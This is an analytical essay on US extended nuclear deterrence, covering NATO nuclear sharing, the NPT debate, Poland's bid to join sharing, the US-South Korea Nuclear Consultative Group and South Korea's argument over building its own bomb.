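A host can refuse to let its own aircraft drop nuclear bombs, as Germany could with its Tornados. This does not give it a veto over the bombs, because American crews could use them from Aviano or fly them somewhere else. The governments involved have not fully published the agreements that determine whether a host could stop American jets from taking off on a nuclear mission from its soil.

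Host countries' officers also learn things about American weapons and plans that Washington would otherwise keep from them, through three layers of agreement that Alberque describes. A treaty-like accord on atomic cooperation, which goes before the US Congress, allows joint planning and training. A stockpile agreement covers custody, security and costs. A host that wants to fly the mission then signs a further agreement between the two air forces. The Americans guarding the bombs also serve as a small tripwire, because an attacker would have to kill them to destroy the weapons.

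Every NATO member except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, whether or not it hosts nuclear weapons. Even Iceland, which has no armed forces, is a member. Hosts probably have more influence in the group, since the mission depends on their bases and pilots.

Host countries do not get the power to fire the weapons, and several allies have decided that the other benefits of hosting are not worth having. Canada and Greece took part but later left, and Denmark and Norway openly opposed having nuclear weapons on their soil, according to Okaz, a Saudi newspaper relaying a Newsweek report. Spain joined NATO in 1982 on the condition that it would host none. Bell (2022) counted 11 allies that were eligible for the nuclear mission and had suitable aircraft, and wrote a dissertation on why they split almost evenly over whether to take part.

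### What West Germany wanted

Nuclear sharing took its present shape largely because of West Germany. Before the country joined NATO in 1955, its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to make nuclear weapons on German soil. He could still acquire them, make them elsewhere with others, or share another country's. In 1956 newspapers reported that the American military was considering cutting about 800,000 troops and relying more on nuclear weapons, and Adenauer began to doubt that the Americans would stay. In 1957 and 1958 his government discussed a joint nuclear programme with France and Italy, but de Gaulle ended the effort when he came to power.

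Washington wanted to give the Germans a nuclear role without giving them their own nuclear weapons. Its most ambitious proposal was the Multilateral Force, which the Eisenhower administration put forward in 1960 and the Kennedy administration reworked. In the later version, 25 surface ships would have carried 200 nuclear missiles, with sailors from several NATO countries on each ship. The participating allies would have jointly owned and funded the fleet, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing.

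West Germany was willing to pay a large share of the cost of missiles it could not launch. Few other allies were interested. France was hostile, Britain proposed a different force, and the Soviet Union made clear it would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that left room for a German share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join in December 1964, and the project faded over the next two years.

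The Nuclear Planning Group replaced it. Defence ministers from seven countries attended its first meeting, in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. According to NATO, the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany originally had permanent seats, and the other eligible allies took turns in the remaining three. *Strategic shift* (2026), an article in the defence magazine Warsight, reports that the rotation ended in 1979, after which every participating ally had a seat. It adds that officials prepare the ministers' work in a High Level Group, which the United States always chairs.

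West Germany had hoped to be part-owner of a nuclear-armed fleet but instead got a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. The seat gave it some influence. In 1969 the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, and his West German counterpart, Gerhard Schröder, led the drafting of NATO's first political guidelines on how it might begin to use tactical nuclear weapons, many of which would have exploded in Germany.

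### Was Bonn satisfied, or was it stopped?

West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. One possible explanation is that the American guarantee and the new consultations gave it enough security to do without a bomb. The Oxford Research Group's briefing attributes to "some" the argument that sharing left potential nuclear powers with much less reason to develop their own weapons.

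Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that West Germany gave up seeking its own nuclear deterrent because Washington threatened to abandon it militarily, not because it trusted the American guarantee. Using the historical record of Bonn's nuclear decisions, he finds that West German leaders never stopped doubting the guarantee and kept trying to get a deterrent until the threat made them stop. He calls such threats alliance coercion, and thinks they work only if the ally depends on the protector's forces and believes the protector will stay if it complies. If West Germany had expected the Americans to leave anyway, the threat would have given it no reason to give up the bomb.

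Alexander Lanoszka reaches a different conclusion in *Atomic Assurance* (2018), which also covers West Germany at length. He finds that American coercion did less to prevent allied nuclear weapons than analysts have assumed, and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States worked best. He also argues that nearby American conventional forces did much to make the nuclear promise believable, and that keeping an ally from starting a weapons programme is easier than stopping one that has begun.

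Part of the difficulty is that reassurance and threats can produce the same result, as the invented example of an ally's choice shows. At 50 per cent trust, the ally builds a bomb because the average loss the bomb prevents (40) exceeds the cost and penalties (30). If consultation raises its trust to 70 per cent, the loss prevented falls to 24 and the ally does not build. If the protector threatens it instead, adding 20 to the penalties but cutting its trust to 40 per cent, the loss prevented rises to 48, the cost and penalties rise to 50, and again the ally does not build. A historian would see a non-nuclear ally in both cases, but the threatened ally trusts its protector less than before and has nearly as much to gain from a bomb as it has to lose.

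The better evidence is how West German leaders behaved once they had their seat, and they still seemed worried. In 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of nuclear complicity between Washington and Moscow, and other conservatives compared the draft NPT to the Versailles treaty imposed on Germany after the First World War. Kiesinger's government never signed the NPT, but Willy Brandt's signed it within weeks of taking office, partly because Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union.

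That record fits Gerzhoy's account of a reluctant government better than the idea of a satisfied ally, but Brandt's decision shows that pressure was not the only cause. West Germany also never began its own weapons programme, so nobody can point to a moment when Washington stopped one. Consultation alone probably would not have been enough in the 1960s, but it may do more to explain why later governments in Bonn and Berlin kept to the bargain long after the threats had ended.

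### Does sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The NPT bars nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone "directly, or indirectly", and bars other members from receiving them. The United States defends nuclear sharing by arguing that no transfer takes place in peacetime, because Americans hold the bombs, and that the treaty would no longer be "controlling" if the allies decided to go to war. American officials gave their allies this interpretation in 1967 and published it during ratification the following year.

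The legal case for nuclear sharing is strong in peacetime, as long as the United States really keeps custody of the weapons. Critics, including many non-aligned states, focus on wartime. They object that the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes no exception for war, and that pilots from non-nuclear states spend years training for something it forbids. If a Dutch pilot took off with a live B61 bomb, it would be hard to argue that the Netherlands had not received a nuclear weapon.

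NATO answers that its bombs were in Europe before the treaty, and that the United States and the Soviet Union settled the question before they agreed on the final text. *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, asks whether Moscow or the other signatories accepted every element of nuclear sharing, including the training and the joint missions, whether the Soviet Union had a similar arrangement with its own allies, and why Russia changed its position in the 2010s. The Soviet Union did have a comparable arrangement. In the late 1960s Poland built depots for Soviet warheads, which Polish forces were to deliver in a war.

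Russia has since weakened its own complaint. When Vladimir Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, he likened the move to what the Americans had long done in Europe, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Weapons in Europe*. Russia also said it was training Belarusian personnel (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). The two powers that wrote most of the treaty now both do what critics of nuclear sharing say it prohibits. Moscow's acceptance in 1968 is good evidence of what the superpowers meant, but weaker evidence of what the dozens of other governments thought they were signing.

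### New hosts, new pilots

On 2 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the United States was discussing with its allies whether to put nuclear weapons in more European countries, partly to make up for possible cuts in American conventional forces. Alberque thinks the headline went too far. He reads the talks as mainly about certifying more allied aircraft and using more airfields, and notes that one of the newspaper's sources said no agreement on new hosts was imminent.

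Later that month the Nuclear Planning Group issued its first ministerial statement since 2007, promising to modernise NATO's nuclear forces and strengthen its planning. A senior NATO official told reporters that the United States was "fully leaning in" to the mission and that the talks had not covered transferring weapons to allies, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*.

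NATO could easily find more aircraft. By Alberque's count, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain will own 213 F-35As, and Canada, Poland and six others that host no American bombs could add between 355 and 391 more. (His own total is a little higher because he counts Belgium twice.) But only about 100 of the bombs are in Europe, and the present fleet can already carry them. The extra jets would add spares, a wider choice of airfields, and more governments with a direct part in the mission. Alberque thinks dispersing the jets could increase the number of targets Russia would have to hit from seven to several hundred.

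Britain is the clearest case of joining for reasons other than firepower. It has its own nuclear missiles on submarines but gave up its air-dropped bombs in the 1990s. It now plans to buy at least 12 F-35As, which would carry American B61s on NATO missions. The British air command, quoted in Rzeczpospolita, describes this as a missing rung on the escalation ladder, meaning an option short of launching a submarine missile. Washington would keep final control over the bombs, so Britain would be no freer to use them than Belgium is.

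Poland wants to take part in nuclear sharing without hosting the bombs. On 27 August 2026 its deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said after meeting the Pentagon's policy chief that Poland did not want nuclear warheads on its territory. Okaz reported that figures close to President Karol Nawrocki attacked the remark. That evening the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, insisted that Poland was still interested in nuclear sharing, according to WP Wiadomości's *Polska chce nuklearnego parasola?* (2026). Spider's Web's *Co z amerykańską bronią jądrową w Polsce?* (2026) described the two statements as compatible, since a country can fly nuclear missions with bombs stored in another country.

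By November Poland had applied to join NATO nuclear sharing. UNN's *Polish pilots will be trained to operate F-35s equipped with nuclear bombs* (2026), relaying the Polish daily Gazeta Wyborcza, reported that Washington was still studying the application. It also reported that warheads were being kept out of Poland because some European allies had raised the NPT's ban on transferring nuclear weapons.

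Poland's status as a non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is an odd reason not to base American bombs there. Germany and Italy have the same status, and bombs under American guard in Poland would raise no legal question that bombs in Germany do not. If anything, critics of sharing find the role of allied pilots hardest to square with the treaty. Poland faces a more specific political obstacle, because in 1997 NATO told Russia that it had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons on the territory of new members. Many in Poland think that pledge no longer applies since Russia invaded Ukraine, but some allies may not want to be the ones to abandon it.

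Flying American nuclear bombs without storing them is also difficult. Poland received its first F-35As in May 2026 and had eight of the 32 it ordered by October, but according to Defence24 it has none of the vaults needed to store the bombs. One proposal is to move American bombs to Polish bases only in a crisis. Those bases would still need secure storage, communications and rehearsed crews, and inspectors would have to approve all of these in peacetime. Russian missiles in Kaliningrad and Belarus could also reach the bases within a few minutes, and Defence24 warns that an arriving shipment could tempt Russia to strike first.

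Poland would gain trained pilots, a veto over their use and a closer view of American planning. It would not have American bombs, or the American soldiers who guard them, on its soil, as host countries have since the 1950s. South Korean politicians who have called for a similar arrangement face the same choice between taking part and hosting the bombs. To judge whether Washington is serious, Defence24 suggests watching for entries in American and NATO budgets, building contracts at particular bases, and the arrival of American nuclear specialists in Poland.

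## The 2023 Washington Declaration: consultation without weapons

South Korea hosts no American nuclear weapons, and its pilots do not train to drop them. It did host them until 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered a worldwide withdrawal of American ground- and sea-based tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind intended for regional wars, as The Korea Times recounted in August 2026. On 26 April 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Yoon Suk Yeol issued the Washington Declaration, which created the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG), a forum where American and South Korean officials discuss nuclear planning. The United States also backs the alliance with about 28,500 troops in the country, but South Korea now learns about American nuclear planning mainly through the NCG.

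### What each side promised

Most of the bargain is in the third of the *Washington Declaration*'s seven paragraphs (White House, 2023), where South Korea expressed "full confidence" in American extended deterrence and Yoon reaffirmed his country's obligations under the NPT. Many South Koreans wanted a bomb of their own, so Washington had good reason to want that commitment in writing. Sohn and Lee (2026), in *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, report that Vipin Narang, who led much of the American work at the Pentagon, has described the NCG as having two equal purposes: deterring North Korea and preventing a South Korean bomb.

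In return, Biden promised that the United States would "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula. Like the 1962 guidelines for NATO, this wording lets a president act without consulting if he thinks there is no time. The promise also covers only the peninsula. If the United States used a nuclear weapon in a war with China over Taiwan, the promise would not require it to consult Seoul, even though China might strike American bases in South Korea in reply.

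Biden also said that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South would meet "a swift, overwhelming and decisive response", and that the full range of American capabilities, including nuclear ones, backed the commitment. The text does not promise nuclear retaliation, although the two statements together are easily read that way. *Nuclear for Nuclear?* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes differences between South Korean and American views on deterring North Korea, and a persistent question over what the allies should say about their response to a nuclear attack.

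The two governments also agreed to plan together for South Korean conventional forces to support American nuclear operations. Their officials would rehearse nuclear crises in table-top simulations, talking through decisions without moving troops. The United States would send its long-range nuclear forces to the peninsula more often.

The USS *Kentucky*, a submarine built to launch nuclear ballistic missiles, docked in Busan that July. According to *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence*, no such submarine had visited a Korean port for 40 years, and a B-52 bomber landed in South Korea in 2023 for the first time in the alliance's history. These visits did not change what the weapons could do. The *Kentucky* can hit North Korea from thousands of kilometres away and is much safer at sea than in port.

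The American president alone still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. South Korea got no veto over their use and no role in releasing them. The day after the summit, a senior US official said that Washington did not see the agreement as nuclear sharing, even de facto, according to The Korea Times' *Washington Declaration will help deter NK threat but not 'nuclear sharing' agreement* (2023).

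### The group and its guidelines

Officials from the White House and the South Korean president's office held the first NCG meeting and promised to meet quarterly "at appropriate levels", according to the White House's *Joint Readout of the Inaugural U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2023). By 2025, senior officials were meeting only twice a year, with working-level meetings in between, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States of America-Republic of Korea Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) Fact Sheet* (2025). The two co-chairs are at the level of assistant secretary, well below the defence ministers who sit in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Other members come from the diplomatic and intelligence services and from US Strategic Command, which operates America's nuclear forces.

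| Meeting | Date and place | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 July 2023, Seoul | List of joint tasks; warning that a nuclear attack would end the North Korean regime |
| 2 | 15 December 2023, Washington | Plan to finish joint guidelines by mid-2024; same warning |
| 3 | 10 June 2024, Seoul | Completed review of the guidelines |
| 4 | January 2025, Washington | Last meeting under Biden |
| 5 | 11 December 2025, Washington | First meeting of Trump's second term; no reference to North Korea in the statement |
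| 6 | 11 June 2026, Seoul | Shared goal of denuclearising North Korea; rules for protecting shared secrets |
| 7 | 7–8 December 2026, Washington | Scheduled |

The guidelines are the group's main product so far. Korea Pro's *Washington and Seoul rush to cement nuclear pact before 2024 US elections* (2023) linked the mid-2024 deadline to uncertainty about the American election. The two sides wanted the guidelines to cover the sharing of sensitive nuclear information, a system for securing it, procedures for consulting in a nuclear crisis, and a direct line between the two presidents.

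Narang and Cho Chang-lae, a South Korean deputy defence minister, signed the document at the Pentagon on 11 July 2024. It is secret, and officials' descriptions of it differ. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Press Statement on the Signing of the Nuclear Consultative Group Guidelines* (2024) refers only to "principles and procedures" for maintaining an effective deterrent. But according to Arab News' *US, South Korea sign nuclear guideline strategy*, Kim Tae-hyo, Yoon's deputy national security adviser, told reporters that American nuclear weapons were "specifically being assigned to missions on the Korean Peninsula".

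Narang said a few days later that the two countries had a "nuclear alliance" (Cho and Kim 2024, *Washington-Seoul alliance is a 'nuclear alliance,' US official says*). He explained that an alliance becomes nuclear whenever the United States formally extends nuclear deterrence to an ally. Iceland is also in a nuclear alliance by that definition, so the label doesn't show what the guidelines changed.

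### What South Korean forces would do

Conventional-nuclear integration is the allies' plan for combining South Korean forces with American nuclear ones. If an American bomber were flying to strike a missile site in North Korea, South Korea could supply information about the target, attack the air defences along the route and escort the bomber with fighters. At the same time, it could carry out Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, its own plan for heavy conventional strikes on the North. Sohn and Lee list all of these as support missions. An American crew would still drop the nuclear bomb, on the American president's order. The NATO allies that fly in Steadfast Noon without nuclear weapons have much the same role.

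This kind of planning could give Seoul information it would not otherwise get. If American bombers needed South Korean escorts, American planners would have to tell South Koreans roughly where and when the bombers were going. But a president could avoid sharing this information by ordering a submarine to fire instead.

Hong Min, a researcher at the Korea Institute for National Unification, told The Korea Times that distance also limits how closely South Korean forces can work with US strategic weapons, because the United States operates them largely from its own mainland. He thinks tactical weapons based in Japan or Guam would make the question of integration much more concrete.

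Much of the work so far has been courses and simulations. The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Fifth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (December 2025) lists a deterrence course for officials, an NCG simulation and table-top exercises on integration. Sohn and Lee complain that no public document has defined how far South Korea's "conventional support" extends.

The question will matter more if South Korea takes over wartime command. An American general would currently command both countries' forces in a war, but the allies plan to put a South Korean general in charge of a combined command. Herald Business' *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance* cites analysts who think the umbrella's credibility after that change will depend partly on working out the details of the integration.

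### From Biden to Trump

In *The Washington Declaration* (2023), Scott Snyder warned that the allies could carry out the agreement quickly only if American credibility lasted. That credibility faced its first hard test when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Nuclear Consultative Group did not meet again until December, eleven months after its last meeting under Biden.

The statement from that meeting did not mention North Korea, an odd omission for a body that exists because of North Korea's nuclear weapons. The American co-chair, Robert Soofer, reiterated the nuclear commitment to South Korea, and his counterpart emphasised that Seoul would lead the peninsula's conventional defence. ABC Color, relaying the Spanish news agency EFE, reported speculation that the two governments had left North Korea out to avoid spoiling a possible meeting between Trump and Kim Jong Un. That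 is plausible, but neither government has confirmed it.

In June 2026, the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026) again mentioned North Korea, citing its advancing nuclear and missile capabilities and confirming the two sides' "shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". Herald Business correctly reported that this was the first NCG statement to include the goal. EFE treated it as the return of standard wording, but the statements from the first three meetings don't mention denuclearisation. Biden and Yoon had endorsed denuclearisation in the Washington Declaration itself, so the allies were restoring an older position.

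The change may have been meant for Beijing as much as Seoul. Kim had just met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and neither had publicly mentioned denuclearisation. A few days before the NCG met, the United States had reaffirmed the goal of denuclearisation in a statement with Japan.

In the declaration and at the first two meetings, the Biden administration warned that a North Korean nuclear attack would meet a swift and overwhelming response. The statements of December 2025 and June 2026 omit that warning. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Press Statement on the 3rd Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) Meeting* (2024) also omitted it, and Biden and Yoon repeated it a month later.

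The new security guidelines are better evidence that the work continues. They set rules for protecting the information that the allies share through the NCG. Officials put the subject on their list in July 2023 and took almost three years to finish the guidelines, but a government that wanted to let the group lapse would be unlikely to have finished them at all.

### The exercise cut of August 2026

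On 16 August 2026, the day before the annual Ulchi Freedom Shield exercise was due to start, Trump announced on social media that he had told his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to "substantially reduce" it because it was too late to cancel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders Pentagon to scale back joint exercises with South Korea* (2026), he complained that the exercise was costly, that it sent a hostile signal to North Korea, which he called "unthreatening and respectful", and that South Korea had refused to help him denuclearise Iran. North Korea had resumed ballistic missile tests earlier that month.

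Ulchi Freedom Shield is an 11-day computer-simulated exercise that usually runs alongside field training. South Korea had planned to send about 18,000 soldiers. When Trump ordered the cuts, nobody outside the two governments knew which parts would be affected. Yang Uk, an analyst at the Asan Institute in Seoul, expected the Americans to keep the simulation and drop costly field training, according to AP's *Drills cut by Trump are central to the US-South Korea alliance* (2026). He also pointed out that commanders rotate, so if a year is skipped, those in charge of the next exercise will not know the procedures.

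The order did not break the Washington Declaration, and none of these reports links it to the NCG's own nuclear simulations. Trump had also suspended joint exercises in 2018, to help nuclear talks with Kim, and the alliance survived. His reasons for the order are more worrying for Seoul than the lost training, because he was willing to cut an exercise to please Kim and to punish South Korea over a war in the Middle East, and he alone would decide whether to use nuclear weapons in South Korea's defence.

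The Pentagon, meanwhile, was trying to make American nuclear threats in Asia more believable. According to Sohn and Lee, its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, had confirmed on 5 August that his office was reviewing its guidance on using nuclear weapons. Colby worried most about a regional war in which an adversary used a nuclear weapon locally and the fighting then spread. The Korea Times, citing other media, reported that the Pentagon was drafting a strategy that would give tactical nuclear weapons a larger role in defending allies against China or Russia. One of its sources said the strategy seemed to be mainly about China and Taiwan, not Korea.

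### Whether to bring the weapons back

The reports revived an old argument in Seoul about whether American nuclear weapons should return. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Redeploying Non-Strategic Nuclear Weapons to South Korea*, from August 2025, had already made an American case for their return. According to The Washington Times (2025), the plan would put a limited number of nuclear bombs at American air bases in South Korea, for American jets to deliver, until new nuclear cruise missiles arrived in five to ten years. Modern Diplomacy's *South Korea's Tactical Nuclear Question* (2026) defends redeployment as a way to keep South Korea from building its own bomb, and as insurance if a crisis over Taiwan drew American forces away.

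The main objection to stationing tactical weapons in South Korea is that the country is small and close to the enemy. Yu Yong-weon, an opposition member of parliament, told The Korea Times that the bombs would have to be kept at air bases whose locations North Korea already knows, making them priority targets. He doubts Washington would take the risk. Hong thinks more credible tactical weapons elsewhere could even weaken the case for stationing any in South Korea.

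At a symposium hosted by South Korea's Strategic Command in Seoul on 24 July 2026, Narang argued against redeploying American nuclear weapons to South Korea. Six weeks after the NCG had adopted denuclearising North Korea as a goal, he called it close to a delusion for now, according to Sohn and Lee. He thought a South Korean bomb would bring long-term pain and risk, and he favoured strengthening the American umbrella. He ruled out ground-based weapons in South Korea and NATO-style sharing because forward-based weapons might not be fully usable in a war and could draw resources and attention from conventional missions. He preferred a new low-yield nuclear cruise missile carried by American submarines.

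Sohn and Lee reply that Narang treated three separate US decisions as one: whether to designate a weapon for a Korean war, where to keep it, and who would fire it. A missile in a submarine near Guam could be designated for Korea without coming near a South Korean base. They accept much of the case against putting bombs on the peninsula, but object that Washington has also used it to close the discussion of South Korea's role. They note that in a 2025 article with Pranay Vaddi, Narang was open to a larger nuclear role for European allies. They say geography may explain why weapons in Asia should be at sea, but not why South Koreans should have no part in planning their use.

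Sohn and Lee want the United States to designate weapons for Korea and let South Korean officers help choose the targets. The two militaries would jointly decide what size of weapon each target requires, how quickly it could arrive and who would do what. Sohn and Lee admit that doing so would make scarce weapons harder to move to another theatre and could alarm China. They argue that Washington already accepts similar drawbacks in Europe and could designate the weapons quietly.

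Sohn and Lee are right that South Korea can help plan a strike without hosting the weapon. Their larger aim, for South Korea to be able to deliver American weapons itself, is harder to separate from basing. They concede that South Korean jets could do this only if the weapons were within reach, so without weapons nearby, South Korea could help only with planning and support. Secretly assigning weapons to Korean missions will do little to reassure the South Korean public if even specialists can't tell whether it has happened. Kim Tae-hyo claimed in 2024 that Washington was already doing this, while Sohn and Lee write as though it was not.

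Both sides of the dispute agree that there is a gap in deterrence. Sohn and Lee imagine North Korea setting off a small nuclear weapon on an uninhabited island. Kim might not believe a threat to destroy Pyongyang in return, because it would be so disproportionate. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, a 5 per cent chance of full retaliation was enough to deter the attacker, but here Kim might put the chance at only 3 per cent, which is too low to deter him. He would lose 40 from a low-yield reply instead of 190, so it would deter him only if he put its chance above 20 per cent.

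In that calculation it matters little whether an American submarine or a South Korean jet delivers the weapon, because the American president would have to release it either way. Using a South Korean pilot would let Seoul refuse a mission, as Germany can with its Tornados, but not order one. Narang therefore has the better argument on deterring North Korea. Sohn and Lee are stronger on assurance, since South Koreans who help choose the targets would have a much better idea of what the United States is prepared to do.

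### What consultation can prove

Consultation can show an ally whether the protector has a workable plan to defend it. South Korean officials who attend the simulations can find out whether American officers have thought about the right targets and whether the two presidents could reach each other in a crisis. The Pentagon would also find it hard to keep up detailed planning for years if it had quietly given up the mission, so regular meetings are some evidence of what American officials intend.

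The talks are much weaker evidence of what a president would do. The United States gives up little by holding them, and a president who ignored them in a crisis would be breaking only a promise to make every effort to consult. In May 2026 Hegseth praised South Korea as a model ally, and three months later Trump ordered him to cut the exercise. South Korean officials could have attended every NCG meeting without learning that the cut was coming.

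The public has even less information, because it sees only the press statements. Do Young Lee (2025) finds that South Korean confidence in the umbrella has declined despite the declaration, the NCG and the more visible American forces. Confidence might have fallen further without them, so the decline does not prove that consultation failed. Lee attributes the decline to growing disagreement between South Koreans and Americans over how to interpret North Korea's nuclear strategy and how the allies should respond to it. Regular meetings between officials may not resolve that disagreement.

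Gary Samore, a former White House arms control coordinator, welcomed the NCG when Biden and Yoon announced it. He told RFA, for its report *Biden warns North Korea*, that the group made the American promise more credible, but that the presence of American military forces mattered most.

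## South Korea's debate over its own nuclear weapons

Large majorities of South Koreans have wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons for as long as pollsters have regularly asked. The government once tried to build them in secret, and the United States made it stop.

### Park Chung-hee's programme

In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to supply most of the soldiers for their own defence. In March 1971 an American infantry division left South Korea, cutting the US force there by about 20,000, to a little over 40,000. The South Korean president, Park Chung-hee, had sent tens of thousands of troops to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam, and had objected to the withdrawal without success. Van Hooft, drawing on Lanoszka's research, notes that Cold War allies tended to read any shift of American forces between regions as a sign of coming abandonment,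 and then to reconsider going without nuclear weapons, as Park did.

In the early 1970s a secret committee of President Park Chung Hee's officials recommended building nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel as the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. South Korea had no such plant, so it negotiated to buy one from France and a research reactor from Canada. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. American officials then looked more closely at which other countries were trying to buy this equipment, and by early 1975 they had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of a weapons programme.

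South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, partly to satisfy Canada, but it kept the French contract. In June, Park told an American journalist that his country would have to develop nuclear weapons if the United States removed its umbrella. Washington pressed France not to sell and held up loans for a South Korean power reactor. The US ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned Seoul that the whole partnership was at risk. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976. A few months later, US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review every part of the relationship, including security and trade, if Seoul pursued a weapons programme.

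These threats worked because Park depended on the United States for troops, arms, export markets and reactor finance. This fits Gerzhoy's account of alliance coercion and Lanoszka's view that economic and technological reliance gives Washington its best leverage. But the threats did not remove Park's reason for wanting a bomb, and President Jimmy Carter strengthened it in 1977 by announcing that the remaining American ground combat troops would leave. Some nuclear research seems to have continued, though accounts differ on how much. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. That October, Park's intelligence chief killed him. Chun Doo-hwan, a general who seized control in a coup that December and became president in 1980, badly wanted American recognition and wound down what was left of the research.

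A small sign of South Korea's earlier interest in nuclear weapons emerged in 2004, when the country admitted that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without telling international inspectors. The quantities were far too small for a weapon.

### Why the question came back

In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that appeared able to reach American cities, so South Koreans could ask de Gaulle's question about their own capital. The North's arsenal has kept growing. AsiaOne's *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026) relays an estimate by VERTIC, a British arms-control organisation, that a new plant at Yongbyon could add about 160 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year to an earlier capacity of about 215. At 25 kilograms per bomb, a common rule of thumb, the total would be enough for 15 bombs a year.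 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in June 2026 that the North was producing material for 10 to 20 weapons a year.

On 11 January 2023 Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that if the North Korean threat worsened, South Korea might bring back American tactical nuclear weapons or build its own, and that it could build them fairly quickly. South Korean presidents had avoided saying this in public for decades. Yoon's office said that the policy had not changed, and in April he reaffirmed the NPT in the Washington Declaration. Two days later, at Harvard University, he said that South Korea could have a bomb within a year if it chose to, but that the decision involved complicated political and economic questions.

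Donald Trump has added to the doubts. As a candidate in 2016 he suggested that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own nuclear weapons, and as president he has referred to North Korea as a nuclear power. In March 2025, two months into his second term, 74.2 per cent of South Koreans expected the American security commitment to weaken, according to *Worth the Squeeze* (Lee and Kang, 2025), a paper from the Asan Institute in Seoul. After Trump cut the joint exercise in August 2026, the retired US ambassador Robert Wood told the Associated Press that Washington should not want South Korea to conclude that nuclear weapons are "the only guarantee it has to ensure its security" (ABC News, *Trump's slight of South Korea in favor of North*, 2026).

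### The argument for a South Korean bomb

The American political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press made the case for a South Korean bomb in a 2021 newspaper article, *Should South Korea Build Its Own Nuclear Bomb?* Press has argued that governments judge a threat by the power and interests behind it. On that view, declarations cannot restore the force that American promises to Seoul have lost, because North Korea can now hit the American mainland and Washington increasingly wants the alliance for containing China, which many South Koreans would rather avoid. Lind and Press also think South Korea could leave the NPT lawfully. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and North Korea's announced withdrawal and later nuclear tests are a strong example of such events.

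Cheong Seong-chang of the Sejong Institute, one of South Korea's best-known advocates of nuclear armament, argues that a South Korean bomb would help the United States too. If Seoul could retaliate for itself, a US president would not have to choose between abandoning an ally and risking an American city. Kim Jong Un would also have less reason to hope that a small nuclear attack would go unanswered, since South Korea has far more at stake in such an attack than the United States does.

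Supporters of a bomb think opponents exaggerate the penalties. Their favourite precedent is India, which tested weapons in 1998 and came under American sanctions. Most of the sanctions were lifted within about three years, and India won an exemption for civilian nuclear trade in 2008. Supporters also point out that South Korea makes memory chips and ships that other countries would struggle to replace. India is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it had never signed the NPT and so broke no treaty by testing. It also had no American garrison to lose, and its economy relied much less on exports than South Korea's does now.

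### What it could cost

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who has visited North Korea's nuclear sites, argued against the idea in *The Disastrous Downsides of South Korea Building Nuclear Weapons* (2023). He thinks people who expect a quick bomb underestimate the work. A deterrent requires a whole arsenal, a supply of plutonium or enriched uranium, factories, delivery systems and people trained to run them. South Korea would probably also want to test a weapon, but it is crowded and has no obvious place to do so.

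Leaving the NPT would also threaten South Korea's electricity supply. The country gets roughly 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and it imports the uranium and has it enriched abroad. Suppliers sell on the condition that the fuel stays under international inspection. Withdrawal would put those contracts at risk, and without new deliveries the reactors would start to shut down once the fuel in stock ran out.

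In June 2026 President Lee ruled out a bomb because a country so dependent on foreign trade could not withstand the sanctions, and because Japan and Taiwan would react. "The whole neighborhood would become filled with nuclear weapons," he said, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee calls denuclearization long-term goal, rules out Seoul's nuclear armament*. The sanctions are the more certain danger. It is uncertain whether Japan would build a bomb too, but a South Korean one would make it easier for Japanese advocates to argue for it.

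Losing the alliance would be the most damaging penalty. If Washington withdrew its troops and its umbrella in protest, South Korea would lose its current protection before it had a weapon to replace it. The ally's decision rule set out earlier leaves out this gap, because it treats the bomb as available as soon as the ally decides to build it. In practice, the penalties would start when the programme became known, years before the bomb could protect the country. North Korea would have its strongest reason to attack during those years, while the new facilities were few and easy to find. An attack would still be a huge gamble, since South Korea has many accurate conventional missiles and American troops might still be there.

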